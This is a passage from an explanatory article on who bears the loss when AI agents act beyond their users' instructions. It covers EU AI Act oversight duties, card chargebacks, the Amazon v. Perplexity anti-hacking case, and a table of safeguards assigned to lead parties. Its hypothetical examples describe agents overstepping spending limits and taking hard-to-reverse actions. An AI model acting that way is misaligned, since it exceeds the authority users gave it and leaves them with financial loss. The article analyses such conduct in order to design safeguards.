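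Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit decisions. An agent that rejects job applicants could be high-risk, but one that tidies folders isn't. Splitting the work between several agents may not change an agent's status. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), draft guidelines from May count a combination of systems that influence one decision as a single system.

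Article 14 also doesn't specify how complete a reversal has to be. For example, a recruiter may be able to change "reject" back to "invite" in the database after the agent has emailed the applicant, but it is unclear whether that counts as reversing the output.

The duty hasn't taken effect yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses in August 2026, but technical standards were late and lawmakers postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems intended for their use.

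### Terms of service and card disputes

When no statute determines who pays, the contract between the user and the agent builder usually does. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, especially if they were hidden or grossly unfair. In the EU, a manufacturer can't exclude its liability under the product liability directive by contract.

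Competition may lead to better terms. In 2023, major AI companies began to protect their customers against copyright claims over AI-generated material. They could offer similar protection for actions the user never requested. Until then, a company choosing an agent should check who bears the cost of such actions and how long the builder keeps logs that would show what happened.

The user can also ask her bank to reverse a charge. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, but a charge is only unauthorized if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who gives an agent her card and tells it to buy shoes for up to $100 has given it some authority, and it isn't settled whether that authority covers a higher price.

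The bank may not know about the limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a November conference discussion about how banks, which may see only what the agent spent, could verify what a shopper had delegated. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage agent risk and are working with the payments company Ant International on a common way to identify agents.

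As well as identifying the agent, the payment record should include the user's limit, in a form that the agent can't edit. The bank could then decline the £250 charge. If the charge still went through, the user could prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions. That would help her in a dispute with the agent builder, even if the store kept the money.

*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. This avoids the question of responsibility and is sensible for a rare or expensive purchase, but less so for weekly groceries, where approval soon becomes a habit.

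### Amazon v. Perplexity

An app can only treat agents differently, for example by holding their deletions for longer, if it knows that an agent is acting. But it can also use that knowledge to block agents. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how these two uses conflict.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it didn't permit this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising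 and upselling.

In March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems. On August 4, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The court considered that Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the opinion's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

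This was the first federal appeals decision on agents under the anti-hacking law. The court ruled only on a preliminary injunction, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court noted the limits of its holding. The court didn't decide who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing. If courts applied the same reasoning to purchases, though, the user would be responsible to the store for whatever her agent did, much as she probably is under UETA.

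The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) suggests that companies may now try to control agents through their terms of service instead. Some restrictions would be reasonable, such as requiring a spending limit from an agent before accepting its order for 101 boxes. But Amazon has its own shopping agent, Alexa+, and a rule that applied only to outside agents would be hard to justify as a safety measure. A ban on all agents could also shut out people with disabilities who rely on one to use the site.

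A fair compromise would be for agents to identify themselves and for app developers to use that information only for safeguards that also apply to their own agents. The rules should be public so that rivals can find out how to comply. Agent builders have little reason to identify their agents unless they can count on app developers to respect this limit, so the compromise probably needs a regulator or an industry standard.

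### A lead party for each measure

The table gives each measure one lead party, because when several companies share a duty, each can easily neglect it. The lead party can use others' work. For example, an app developer can use a platform's ready-made label for "delete photo", and small developers should be able to rely on platform snapshots until enough people use agents with their apps.

When a measure is missing, its lead party should normally pay for the resulting loss. Some losses will happen even when everyone has done their part. The agent builder is the best candidate to pay for these, since it earns money from the agent's autonomy and can spread the cost over all its customers. It would then raise its prices, so careful users would pay for careless ones. To limit this, the builder could pay less when the user who suffered the loss had turned off a safeguard.

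| Measure | Lead party | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility labels | App developer | Knows what each action does and what would reverse it | Small developers may not have time, and if agents treat unlabeled actions as irreversible, users may switch to larger competitors' apps |
| Undo | App developer, with platform snapshots as a fallback | Can reverse one change and keep later work | Costs too much for apps that agents rarely use |
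| Grace period | Platform or cloud service that stores the data | Can apply the delay to every route, including old APIs | Adds storage costs and can conflict with a user's right to have data erased |
| Confirmation | Agent builder | Has the user's instructions and decides when the agent acts alone | Can sell its agent more easily if the agent asks less often |
| Isolation | Operating system | Can enforce limits that the agent can't change | A platform could use the limits to keep out rival agents while exempting its own |
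| Recovery testing | Organization that deploys the agent | Is the only party that knows its particular mix of agent, apps and backups | Households and small firms can't run such tests, so they depend on what the agent builder has tested |
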